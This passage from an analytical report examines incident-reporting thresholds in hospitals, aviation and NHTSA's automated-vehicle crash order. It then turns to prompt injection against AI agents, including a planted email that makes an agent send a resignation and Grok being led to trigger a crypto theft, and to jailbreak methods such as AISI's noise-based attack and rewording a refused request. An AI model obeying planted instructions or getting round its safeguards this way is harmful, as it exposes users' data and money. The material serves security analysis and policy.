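Incident reporting has been studied more in hospitals, many of which borrowed the idea from aviation. *How Effective Are Incident-Reporting Systems for Improving Patient Safety?* (Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey, 2015) reviewed 43 studies, of which eight compared incident reporting with other ways of finding errors and 35 looked at what reporting had changed. The review found some evidence that hospitals altered procedures after reports, but little evidence that patients were harmed less or that managers dealt with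 the underlying causes. Reporting may still help, because serious harm is rare enough that a small study can easily miss an improvement, and a hospital whose staff begin to trust the system may record more incidents while becoming safer.

Hospitals also miss far more than pilots seem to. Classen and colleagues (2011), in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater Than Previously Measured*, used several methods to look for harm in the records of 795 patients at three US hospitals. Together the methods found 393 cases, of which staff had voluntarily reported four, or about 1%. Three hospitals are a small sample, and the study did not test whether fuller reporting would have prevented any harm.

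Making reports mandatory does not solve this by itself. Controllers at Washington filed about eight mandatory reports a year on close calls with helicopters. Airline pilots voluntarily filed more than twice as many, though the two groups did not see the same events. A former quality specialist at the tower told the NTSB that controllers often failed to report lost separation and that managers discouraged them because reports made the tower "look bad". She also described retaliation for raising safety problems.

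Protection from punishment appears to matter more. Until 2001, Danish air traffic controllers could face penalties for the errors they reported. Denmark then made reporting compulsory, confidential and free of punishment. Controllers filed 15 reports in the year before the change and about 980 in the year after, according to Nørbjerg's *The Creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control* (2003). Because Denmark made all three changes together, the figures cannot show how much each contributed, and they don't measure how many accidents were avoided.

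Protecting people who report hazards does not always get them to report, though. Army helicopter pilots in Washington told investigators that they felt free to raise concerns with their commanders, yet they had filed no hazard reports on any subject in the year before the collision. They gave no reasons, but the NTSB cites research in which other pilots blamed the effort of filing, fear of consequences and doubt that anything would improve. Such doubt would have been reasonable in Washington, given what happened to the controllers' proposals.

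### Acting on the number

Two of the 50 recommendations in the NTSB's final report address the lack of a count of near misses. The NTSB asked the FAA to define close encounters objectively and publish a database of them, and to tell everyone involved in a near miss while the data are still available. There is some evidence that telling them helps. One helicopter operator changed its procedures after learning during the investigation that its aircraft had been setting off collision warnings in airliners.

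Neither recommendation sets a number of encounters at which somebody must act. The database would let the FAA monitor how often and where close encounters happen, but the radar records it already had allowed that too. In *Testimony of Bryan Bedford, FAA Administrator*, Bedford told a Senate subcommittee that the problem was "a failure to translate that data into action" rather than a lack of data.

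So far the FAA has acted by removing the hazard instead of setting a limit on encounters. It closed the stretch of Route 4 beside the airport in March 2025. A year later, after searching national data for places where helicopters routinely crossed the paths of airliners, it suspended visual separation between helicopters and airplanes around busy airports, so controllers must now use radar to keep them a set distance apart. In September 2026 the NTSB called the FAA's responses to 11 of its 33 recommendations unacceptable (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*). In November a review that Congress commissioned from the National Academies found that some of the weaknesses persisted (UA.News, 2026, *US calls for stronger flight safety near Washington*).

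The FAA could easily have written a numerical rule. If it had required a formal review of any helicopter route system with ten passes within 500 feet in a year, Washington would have qualified in about two months at its average rate. Nobody knows how many other airports would have qualified. If most did, the reviews might have become as perfunctory as the checks on the 874 encounters. EU law has a similar rule for financial firms, which must add up related computer incidents that share a cause. The main AI reporting laws judge each incident separately, as Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*.

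If ten voluntary reports triggered a review that might cut an airport's traffic, managers who already disliked reports would have more reason to discourage them, and the count could fall while the danger grew. Radar counts don't depend on anyone's willingness to report, so a rule could use them to trigger reviews and use the confidential reports to find out why the aircraft were coming so close.

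## Crash reports for automated vehicles: a reporting rule and its revisions

Regulators who want to know how self-driving cars fail depend largely on the companies that make and run them, because roads have no equivalent of the radar that can count close passes between aircraft whether or not anyone files a report. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, ordered those companies to report crashes. Its Standing General Order has become one of the longest-running mandatory reporting schemes for AI-controlled products. NHTSA has amended it three times, most recently in June 2025, when it raised the incident threshold.

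### The 2021 order

The order covers driver assistance (Level 2) and automated driving (Levels 3 to 5). Driver assistance steers and controls speed at the same time but needs a driver who watches the road throughout. Automated driving, which robotaxis use, does all the driving in at least some conditions. Before 2021, manufacturers sent NHTSA quarterly reports of some deaths and injuries, but only if someone had alleged a defect. According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, those reports did not identify which vehicles had either system.

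Under NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021), a company had to report a crash if the system had been on at any point in the last 30 seconds before it. Switching off just before impact therefore did not exempt a crash. The company had one day from learning of the crash, and owed an update on the tenth day, if any of these things had happened:

- someone died or went to hospital
- a vehicle needed towing
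- an air bag went off
- the crash involved a "vulnerable road user", such as a pedestrian or cyclist

Companies with automated driving systems also had to report every other crash, however minor, by the middle of the following month. A company with nothing to report had to confirm that every month. The deadline applied even if a company had learned of a crash only from an unverified news story or a lawsuit, and it could be fined $22,992 a day for a late or incomplete report. NHTSA served the order on 108 companies, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021).

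This threshold was based on harm, since it required a crash that caused damage, but it was very low. NHTSA wanted reports of small crashes as warnings of larger ones. It wrote in the order that the search for defects "does not and should not wait for injuries or deaths to occur".

### The Cruise report

The first amendment, in August 2021, changed nothing of substance. The second took effect in May 2023 and included some changes that the industry had wanted, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023). It gave companies five days instead of one to report a crash that led only to a tow or an air bag deployment.

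Five months later, on October 2, 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a robotaxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Then it started to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise's staff knew about the dragging by the next morning. Cruise's report to NHTSA that day and its ten-day update both described the collision but omitted the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for driverless cars, said that Cruise had shown it video only up to the car's first stop and that the department had learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise disputed this. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24.

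In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. That November it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine in return for deferred prosecution. NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) had set the maximum penalty at $26,315 per violation per day, so the $1.5 million equals 57 days of a single violation. The suspension hurt Cruise far more than these penalties. The company took all its driverless cars off the road, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

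The threshold worked, because the crash clearly met the criteria and Cruise reported it on time. But the form asks for a written account of what happened, and Cruise, which had the most to lose, decided what to include. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and did not find that staff had set out to mislead anyone. Cruise's later admission is hard to reconcile with the firm's account. Cruise left the worst fact out of a safety report, even if no one planned to hide it.

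The omission came to light because the robotaxi had recorded everything and more than one agency was asking about it. A privately owned car that crashes on an empty road with driver assistance on may leave much less evidence, so it is hard to tell from one exposed case how often companies leave things out. Some people have since asked NHTSA to require independent checks of the reports. NHTSA declined in its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) because checking would delay reports that it wants while the evidence is fresh. Instead, it compares the reports with police records, news stories and consumer complaints.

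### The June 2025 amendment

In early 2025, some people speculated that the new administration would repeal the order, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. NHTSA kept the order but required less reporting. Sedgwick (2025), a claims and recall company, describes the change as part of a wider plan to speed up the use of automated vehicles and keep the United States competitive with China.

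| What the crash involved | From June 2021 | From May 2023 | From June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or a trip to hospital | 1 day | 1 day | 5 days |
| Pedestrian, cyclist or similar struck | 1 day | 1 day | 5 days |
| Pedestrian or cyclist involved but not struck or taken to hospital | 1 day | 1 day | No longer a trigger |
| Air bag only | 1 day | 5 days | 5 days |
| Tow only, automated driving | 1 day | 5 days | 5 days |
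| Tow only, driver assistance | 1 day | 5 days | Not reportable |
| Lesser damage above $1,000, automated driving | Monthly | Monthly | Monthly |
| Damage of $1,000 or less, automated vehicle hit by another vehicle | Monthly | Monthly | Not reportable |

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) also ended the ten-day update and the monthly confirmation that there was nothing to report. When several companies share responsibility for a vehicle, usually only one now has to report its crash. The order no longer includes the passage about not waiting for injuries or deaths.

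NHTSA said the one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while the agency often did not follow up for several days. Companies usually telephoned about the most noteworthy crashes anyway. It also said that multiple reports of the same crash added little and sometimes caused confusion, and that "fender bender" reports were less likely to be useful. The agency estimates that the total time companies spend complying fell from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208.

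Losing the one-day deadline seems to matter little, since it had not made Cruise's report any more complete. The savings were also small. The reduction of 12,111 hours is worth roughly $1.5 million a year across some 110 companies, at the agency's average wage of about $126 an hour, and part of it reflects better estimates rather than lighter rules.

The loss of some required reports matters more. If a robotaxi brakes hard for no reason and the car behind bumps it, causing $800 of damage, the company no longer has to report the crash, although unexplained braking is the kind of precursor that the 2021 order was likely to catch. A manufacturer also doesn't have to report that its driver-assistance system steered a car into a barrier and wrecked it, if no air bag went off and nobody went to hospital. NHTSA bases its case for dropping minor crashes on its experience of reading thousands of reports,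 but its 2026 notice gives no count of how many reports of minor crashes had led to anything.

Peter Simshauser signed the 2025 version as NHTSA's chief counsel. The 2021 and 2023 versions had listed him as a recipient, because he was then general counsel of Motional, a developer of driverless cars. Jeffrey Eyres, the NHTSA lawyer who took companies' questions about the 2021 order, was Ford's contact for it by 2025. Such moves are common in a specialised field, and they give an agency people who know what reporting requires of companies. Simshauser's move also meant that a former lawyer for a company subject to the order helped decide how much of the reporting burden was unnecessary.

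Critics have objected more to what the order never required than to its new deadlines. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* supports keeping the scheme but objects that companies can ask NHTSA to withhold from the public the written account of a crash. It also argues that companies able to monitor their cars should have a duty to look for crashes. At present, they have to report a crash only once they hear of it. Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio from a social media post two weeks later, and of another in Philadelphia a month later, when federal investigators called. Ford was collecting data from its cars at the time but had not designed that system to transmit crash data.

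### Why the counts mislead

NHTSA publishes the reports every month, and anyone can count them by company. But the order does not require companies to state how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel. Without those figures, the counts don't show which company's cars crash more often. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns readers about this, and adds that a manufacturer whose cars transmit crash data may report more crashes simply because it hears of more.

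The two problems can combine. Suppose Maker A sells driver-assistance cars that transmit crash data automatically, while Maker B learns of a crash only if an owner complains or a lawyer writes to it.

| | Maker A | Maker B |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven in a year | 50 million | 10 million |
| Crashes that meet the criteria | 100 | 40 |
| Crashes the maker hears of and reports | 90 | 12 |
| Reports per million miles | 1.8 | 1.2 |
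| Actual crashes per million miles | 2 | 4 |

Maker A reports seven and a half times as many crashes as B. Dividing by mileage narrows the gap, but A still looks worse because it detects a larger share of its crashes, even though B's cars crash twice as often. Mileage data would solve most of this problem for robotaxis, because their operators run the cars themselves and record nearly everything. For driver assistance, NHTSA would also need an estimate of how many crashes each manufacturer misses. Even then, a fleet that drives mostly on motorways would be hard to compare with one that drives in cities.

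Late reports distort the counts further. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into why Tesla had reported many crashes months after they happened. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

Researchers have to clean the data heavily before they can use it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, compared robotaxis and other driverless vehicles with human drivers. In its comment to NHTSA, IIHS (2026) reported that it had excluded 25% of the unique records because the event was off public roads, happened under manual control or was not a crash. It excluded 78% of the rest as milder than anything people normally report to the police, which left about one record in six. The institute also complained of contradictory duplicate records of the same crash.

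IIHS agrees with NHTSA that the old threshold required reports of a great many trivial events. It would set the threshold closer to the level at which drivers report crashes to the police, with a simpler form for minor crashes if NHTSA still wants those reports to find defects. It also wants every company to report its monthly mileage by location. This looks feasible, at least for driver assistance. MITRE (2025), a non-profit that does research for government, pooled mileage from several manufacturers and got results in line with earlier studies, even though the manufacturers had collected the figures in different ways.

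In May 2026, NHTSA refused to add mileage to its crash-reporting order. It called the order an "early-warning mechanism" for finding defects, not a tool for ranking companies, and said it can ask for mileage once it opens an investigation. That is a fair answer for some defects. In October 2024, the agency opened an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, a driver-assistance system, after finding four reports of crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. Four similar crashes are reason enough to ask questions, however far the cars have driven. NHTSA says that driver-assistance reports have informed "numerous" investigations. It handles recalls under separate rules, so the crash data do not show how many recalls resulted from the reports.

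The reports are less useful for judging whether a system is getting worse. NHTSA expects about 9,100 crash reports a year. If that figure doubles, the agency will not be able to tell from the reports whether the software has deteriorated or companies have put twice as many cars on the road. As with the helicopters over Washington, nobody has set a number at which the agency must act.

### The order in late 2026

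In May 2026 NHTSA left the order unchanged, and the current version runs until April 2028. The agency also rejected requests to cover near misses, saying this would add to the reporting burden. Before the 2025 amendment it had announced that it would propose a permanent regulation, according to Honigman's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*, and in May 2026 it was still planning one. A separate planned rule on assessing automated driving would include measures for tracking safety outcomes.

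On July 8, 2026, NHTSA wrote to developers of driverless cars about a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency workers (Mondaq, *Green Lights And Red Flags*, 2026). Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flares and traffic cones. A robotaxi that delays an ambulance without touching anything has not crashed, so the crash-reporting order does not require a report, even if the patient dies because of the delay. Three weeks later, NHTSA allowed Zoox, a robotaxi company, to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years.

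## Prompt injection: releasing AI agents with a known flaw

Companies have released AI agents with a flaw, prompt injection, that at least one of them never expects to fix completely. In December 2025, OpenAI demonstrated the flaw in a test of its own browser agent. A planted email contained instructions to resign on the user's behalf. When the user later asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, it found the email and sent the chief executive a resignation letter instead.

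### One stream of text

A language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and whatever the agent has fetched as one sequence of text. Markers show where each part begins, but the model only learns in training to give some parts more authority than others, and nothing forces it to. Programmers dealt with a similar weakness in databases by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. Today's language models have no equivalent way to separate instructions from data.

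Models may not rely much on the markers. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that models judge who is speaking largely by the style of the text (described in Willison 2026). When they reworded attacks so that the style no longer matched what a model expects in a trusted section, the attacks' average success rate fell from 61% to 10%, although a human reader would have seen the same meaning. They expect defenders to keep chasing new variants until models can truly tell the speakers apart.

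### What the developers say

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes prompt injection as unlikely ever to be fully solved, much like online scams. OpenAI trains an AI attacker to find new injections and then trains the agent to resist them. It also advises users to keep the agent logged out of websites where possible, check its confirmation requests and give it narrow tasks. The Decoder objected to the comparison with scams, arguing that people can learn to spot a scam but only OpenAI can repair its model, and that the comparison makes it seem acceptable for agents to fall for tricks because humans do.

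Anthropic has been more confident about its own products. In August 2026 it made "auto mode" the default for most plans of Claude Code, its coding agent. A classifier now decides which of the agent's actions to allow, so the user doesn't have to approve each one. Cat Wu of Anthropic had told Willison that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack". Anthropic was more careful in its September assessment of Claude Fable 5.1, where it called prompt injection one of its highest priorities and warned that any agent that can both read private data and act for the user is exposed.

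### What the success rates measure

Fable 5.1 did well on a benchmark from Gray Swan, a security company. The benchmark replays 1,804 attacks that people devised in public competitions and that worked on several models. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. With 15 attempts, they succeeded 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most others. But the benchmark only measures resistance to known attacks, so Anthropic also reports tests with attacks developed against its earlier models.

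| Test of Fable 5.1 | Tries per scenario | Successful tries, no injection safeguards | Scenarios broken at least once | Successful tries, with safeguards | Scenarios broken, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older attacker | 200 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Controlling a desktop | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
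| Browsing | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

Both coding tests use the same 40 scenarios and differ only in the attacker, an AI system that Gray Swan trained for longer the second time. The longer training raised the attacker's success rate against another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, from 2.68% to 90.93%. Anthropic points out that the coding and desktop tests favour the attacker, who trains on the test scenarios and gets 200 tries at each, while a real attacker usually doesn't know the target's set-up and risks detection with each attempt. That is a fair reason not to read 57% as a forecast, but a low figure may only show that the attacker was weak.

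In the coding tests, one of Anthropic's own safeguards against misuse by users seems to have made the product easier for outsiders to hijack. When its classifier flags a request as possible hacking, the request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. About 64% of requests in the harder coding test went to the older model, and every successful attack came through it. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack, though the two groups of requests may have differed in other ways. Anthropic says it is working on the problem.

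According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, attacks typed in by a user succeeded against the largest GPT-5.6 model about 0.05% of the time in August 2026, while instructions hidden in web pages, files and other material succeeded between 2.94% and 3.77% of the time, depending on the model. These are averages over OpenAI's own test environments, so they can't be compared with Anthropic's figures and are a poor guide to how often a customer's agent will be hijacked.

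### A small rate, many attempts

If an attacker makes 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, the chance that all of them fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The attacker therefore has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
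| 4% | 34% | 98% | over 99.9% |

Real attempts are not independent, because some tasks resist nearly every attack and others fail often. In the browsing test, 29 of 1,100 attempts succeeded. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, they would have broken about 26 of the 110 scenarios, but they broke 10. VentureBeat reports that in one test of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, single attempts succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and by the 200th attempt 78.6% of attacks had succeeded at least once. Independent attempts would have reached that level after about eight. So 63% is roughly the most an attacker can expect from repeating the same kind of attempt on one target. An attacker who learns from each failure may do better.

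Clustering doesn't protect against an attacker who doesn't care which agents are compromised. Someone who sends a planted email to 100,000 agents, at a 1% success rate, can expect about 1,000 successes however they are distributed, unless the developer notices and blocks the attack partway through.

Before Anthropic changed the default in Claude Code, a testing firm called Trajectory Labs made 720 injection attempts against auto mode, and none worked. By the same calculation as for the shuttle's 24 clean flights, the true success rate could still have been as high as 0.4%, and that applies only to attacks like the ones the firm tried. Later in August the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack that gets Claude Code in auto mode to run malicious code from a downloaded archive. By his account, it works 80% of the time. As one reader pointed out and Willison accepted, this isn't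 strictly prompt injection, since the model never follows planted instructions. In a few of Rehberger's runs, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to shut it down, but auto mode blocked the command.

### Rehberger's and Willison's warnings

Rehberger had warned in December 2025 that organisations confuse "the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security". In an essay that Willison (2025) quotes in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, he argued that vendors treat a model's output as reliable although the model will not consistently follow instructions, especially when an attacker is involved. Because nothing goes wrong most of the time, companies lower their guard and drop human review, a pattern he described using Vaughan's term, the normalization of deviance.

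Willison also worried that people might not care without a headline-grabbing case of real economic harm. In *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends* (2026), he forecast a "Challenger disaster" for the security of coding agents within the year. He included himself among the people who run agents with almost unlimited access to their computers, and said he felt reassured each time nothing broke. He also admitted that he had predicted a major prompt injection attack every six months and had been wrong every time. In May he wrote that the disaster still had not happened, and in August that he would dearly like to be proved wrong by the end of the year.

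Prompt injection resembles the shuttle's O-ring problem in some ways. Developers know of the flaw, each month without a disaster makes it seem less serious, and agents are getting more freedom. But the damage to the O-rings grew worse while NASA was accepting it, whereas the measured success rate of injections has fallen. Anthropic reported that, without safeguards, attacks on its browser agent succeeded 31.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 3.70% against its successor, Opus 5.

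Anthropic also had evidence for removing the human approvals. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, it replaced one routine approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode would have blocked 89% of such commands. Dropping a check that failed so often hardly fits the pattern Vaughan described. But the 11% that auto mode would miss is still a large gap if attackers are looking for it. Attackers also choose their targets, so a quiet period when agents controlled little money is a poor guide to what will happen when agents control more.

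### The case for living with the flaw

Every security team accepts some risk. Banks issue cards knowing that criminals will misuse some of them, and software companies release browsers knowing that researchers will find security flaws. If something limits the damage from successful attacks on an AI agent, the harm may be small and insurable, and waiting for a perfect agent would mean giving up a useful product to avoid it.

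Willison proposes limiting the damage. An agent can leak private data if it can read that data, reads text from strangers and has a way of sending data out, so removing any one of these stops the leak. OpenAI took that approach with Lockdown Mode, which it released for personal accounts in June 2026. The mode limits the outgoing connections that could carry data away, though a planted instruction can still distort an answer. Rehberger similarly recommends running unattended coding agents in a sandbox with restricted network access and no access to passwords.

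Such rules can have flaws too. Claude's web tool could open only certain addresses, to stop attackers from smuggling data out inside a link. In July 2026 Willison reported that a researcher, Ayush Paul, had bypassed the rule and extracted a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links in the pages it had fetched, which closed that route. A model's judgement is harder to fix because an attacker can always try new wording.

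How much an additional AI check helps is hard to predict. The probes that inspect incoming text cut the stronger coding attacker's success by more than three quarters against Fable 5.1, but by only about a fifth against a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5. Developers therefore can't calculate the combined failure rate of two layers by multiplying their separate rates.

Hard limits also make agents less useful. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said that Lockdown Mode was meant only for people at elevated risk. Willison inferred from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined thief.

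### Losses in 2026

Early in May 2026 an attacker got Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to post a reply containing a payment command. Bankrbot, a trading bot that obeyed commands in Grok's posts, then transferred cryptocurrency worth about $200,000, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *X user asked Grok to translate a Morse code message*. The Insider's *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте* reports that Bankr, the company behind the bot, had once blocked commands from Grok to prevent such attacks but had not carried the block over to the latest version. The attacker returned 80% of the money, and Bankr restored the block.

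Later that month Bankr lost at least $170,000 from 14 more wallets and promised full compensation. The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks As Platform Confirms Wallet Breach* (2026) attributes this theft, too, to the link between Grok and the bot. If that is right, the restored block failed, but the article may have confused the two thefts.

Other cases did less damage. The makers of Cline, a coding agent, were slow to act on a researcher's report of an injection flaw, and somebody used the flaw to publish a tampered version of the agent. That version installed another AI agent on users' machines but did nothing more harmful. Microsoft had 144 days' notice of a way to make hidden instructions copy themselves between Word documents through its Copilot assistant. When the researcher published the method in July, Microsoft still had no fix for the whole class of attack.

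Small thefts could go unnoticed for longer than large ones. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* describes websites containing instructions for visiting agents to pay fees of $1 to $5. The security firm Zscaler, which found the sites, suspects that the attackers chose these amounts to stay under fraud alerts and agents' spending limits. Four of the 26 models it tested paid. The attackers' wallet had received some payments, but none matched the requested fee, so no victim has been confirmed.

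Bankr changed its controls because of the thefts, but the dates give little sign that the thefts influenced the larger developers. OpenAI had announced Lockdown Mode in February, before either theft, and Anthropic loosened Claude Code's approvals three months after them, based on its test results. Both companies were already spending heavily on defences, so Willison's worry that nobody will act before a large public loss is too strong, although OpenAI did make its strictest protection optional.

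### A limit, an owner and a date

A developer that deliberately accepts a risk should be able to state the highest attack rate it will tolerate, who accepted the risk and when that person will review the decision. Anthropic publishes more of this than most developers, and its practice of reporting new figures with each major model amounts to a regular review. But its assessment of Fable 5.1 gives no injection rate that would delay a release or lead the company to switch off auto mode, although the same document compares the model with written thresholds for covert influence campaigns.

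The date matters because an attack success rate becomes outdated even if the model stays the same. Suppose a developer let agents make payments unsupervised only while fewer than 3% of attacks on Gray Swan's benchmark succeeded within 15 attempts. Opus 5 would have qualified in July, when The Decoder reported its score as 2.0%. By September, after Gray Swan added new attacks, it scored 4.8%. A named owner might have helped at Bankr, where the block on Grok's commands was lost in a rewrite, apparently without anyone having to approve its removal.

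NASA had all three for the O-rings, and Mulloy still waived the launch constraint six times. A developer would also have to decide in advance what happens when an attack rate exceeds the limit, and give the power to waive it to someone who isn't responsible for the product's launch.

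## The Claude Fable 5 jailbreak and the attempt to grade severity

Before 2026, developers tolerated most jailbreaks but treated universal ones in weapons-related areas as serious. Nobody had agreed how bad a lesser jailbreak had to be to require action. So when the US government ordered Anthropic on June 12 to cut off foreign users of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the two sides had no common way to describe the flaw they were arguing about. Within three weeks, Anthropic published a draft scale that grades jailbreaks from 0 to 4.

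### Practice before June 2026

In ChatGPT's early days, users shared a block of text called "Do Anything Now". When they added it to almost any request, the chatbot would answer questions it otherwise refused, including ones about hacking and about chemical and biological weapons. Developers have since added classifiers, paid outsiders to report failures and let government institutes test models before release. In *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, says these measures have brought real progress but that every model remains vulnerable in principle.

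Anthropic offered bounties of up to $15,000 for new universal jailbreaks in high-risk areas such as chemical and biological weapons, and later up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks on weapons topics. Neither offer covered jailbreaks that worked on only one question. Anthropic set each award at its own discretion, using an internal rubric.

Meanwhile, Anthropic sold models with many known jailbreaks. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that tests by 0DIN, a group that collects jailbreaks, found 130 that worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5 on its first day. The June shutdown cut the Fable 5 tests short, so 11 is a minimum. The counts don't show how dangerous each jailbreak was. Opus 4.8 stayed on sale throughout the shutdown.

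Even universal jailbreaks did not lead to recalls. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours, but the model was still publicly available in June.

AISI had developed a stronger attack method that February, a month after Anthropic reported that 1,700 hours of testing and 198,000 attempts had produced no universal jailbreak against its defences. An outside attacker normally sees only that a model has refused and can't tell how close the attempt came. AISI's researchers added random noise to a batch of harmful requests until some got past the filters, and used the share that got through as a score. They adjusted the attack text to raise the score, reduced the noise and repeated until the text worked on requests with no noise.

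### From the release to the order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work. Fable 5 was released to the public, so only its safeguards prevented people from using those skills. In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of staff working on these safeguards.

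AISI tested the launch version and, according to SC Media, took a few hours to develop a jailbreak for single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, the jailbreak could sometimes get the model to take several malicious steps as an agent, though the model never completed a long attack. AISI warned that the testing window was short and that the time needed to develop the jailbreak did not measure how robust the safeguards were. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team (the people who attack a model to find its weaknesses), wrote on release day that the team had made "substantial progress" toward a universal jailbreak. Anthropic reported the result in Fable 5's model card and released the model anyway.

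The order followed a different finding. According to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials and told them that Amazon's researchers had used Fable 5 to get "information that could be used in cyberattacks". David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, wrote that the White House had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to patch or withdraw the model and that Amodei had declined. Anthropic's statement that day does not mention the request.

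The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday, June 12. Willison's script, which sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, lost access at 9:59 pm. The department had used export controls, and according to CNAS this was the first time the government had done so to restrict an AI model. The British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of hospitals and companies in Britain had lost access overnight.

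### How narrow the bypass was

Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, reproduced the exploit code. Anthropic classed the bypass as one that reached into its safety margin, the probably harmless requests it blocks as a precaution.

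Anthropic also showed the report behind the order to Katie Moussouris, a security expert who had built Microsoft's first bug bounty and said Anthropic was not paying her. In her account, which Willison quotes, the researchers gave Fable 5 code with known or planted flaws. It refused to "review the code for security issues" but complied when asked to "fix this code", and after several manual steps the researchers had scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris argued that this was ordinary defensive work and that Anthropic could not remove the ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs.

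Officials said little in public except that their source was a "highly credible trusted partner". A better case can be made from what they knew. Fable 5 had refused a task and then done much of it once somebody reworded the request. Three days after the launch, nobody could say what else rewording might get it to do, and the model behind the safeguards was the best available at hacking. According to Sacks, its maker had also declined to act. On this precursor-based view, it matters little that Haiku could write the same exploit code, because the worry was the weakness in the safeguards and what else might get past them.

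Anthropic replied that the core barrier had held, and its tests support this for what the Amazon report covered. They can't show what a longer search with the same trick would have found. Judging by the published descriptions, AISI's jailbreak was more worrying because it drew out malicious answers and actions, yet no order followed when Anthropic disclosed it at launch. The different outcomes seem to depend less on severity than on who reported the problem, to whom, and how the company responded. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the dispute might come down to "an attitude fix".

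The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* describes the fix as a single filter tuned to the one technique Amazon had flagged. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, reviewed the safeguards first and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", in a statement quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The statement doesn't mention any test the model had to pass, so the threshold for lifting the order was unwritten, like the one for imposing it.

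### The draft severity scale

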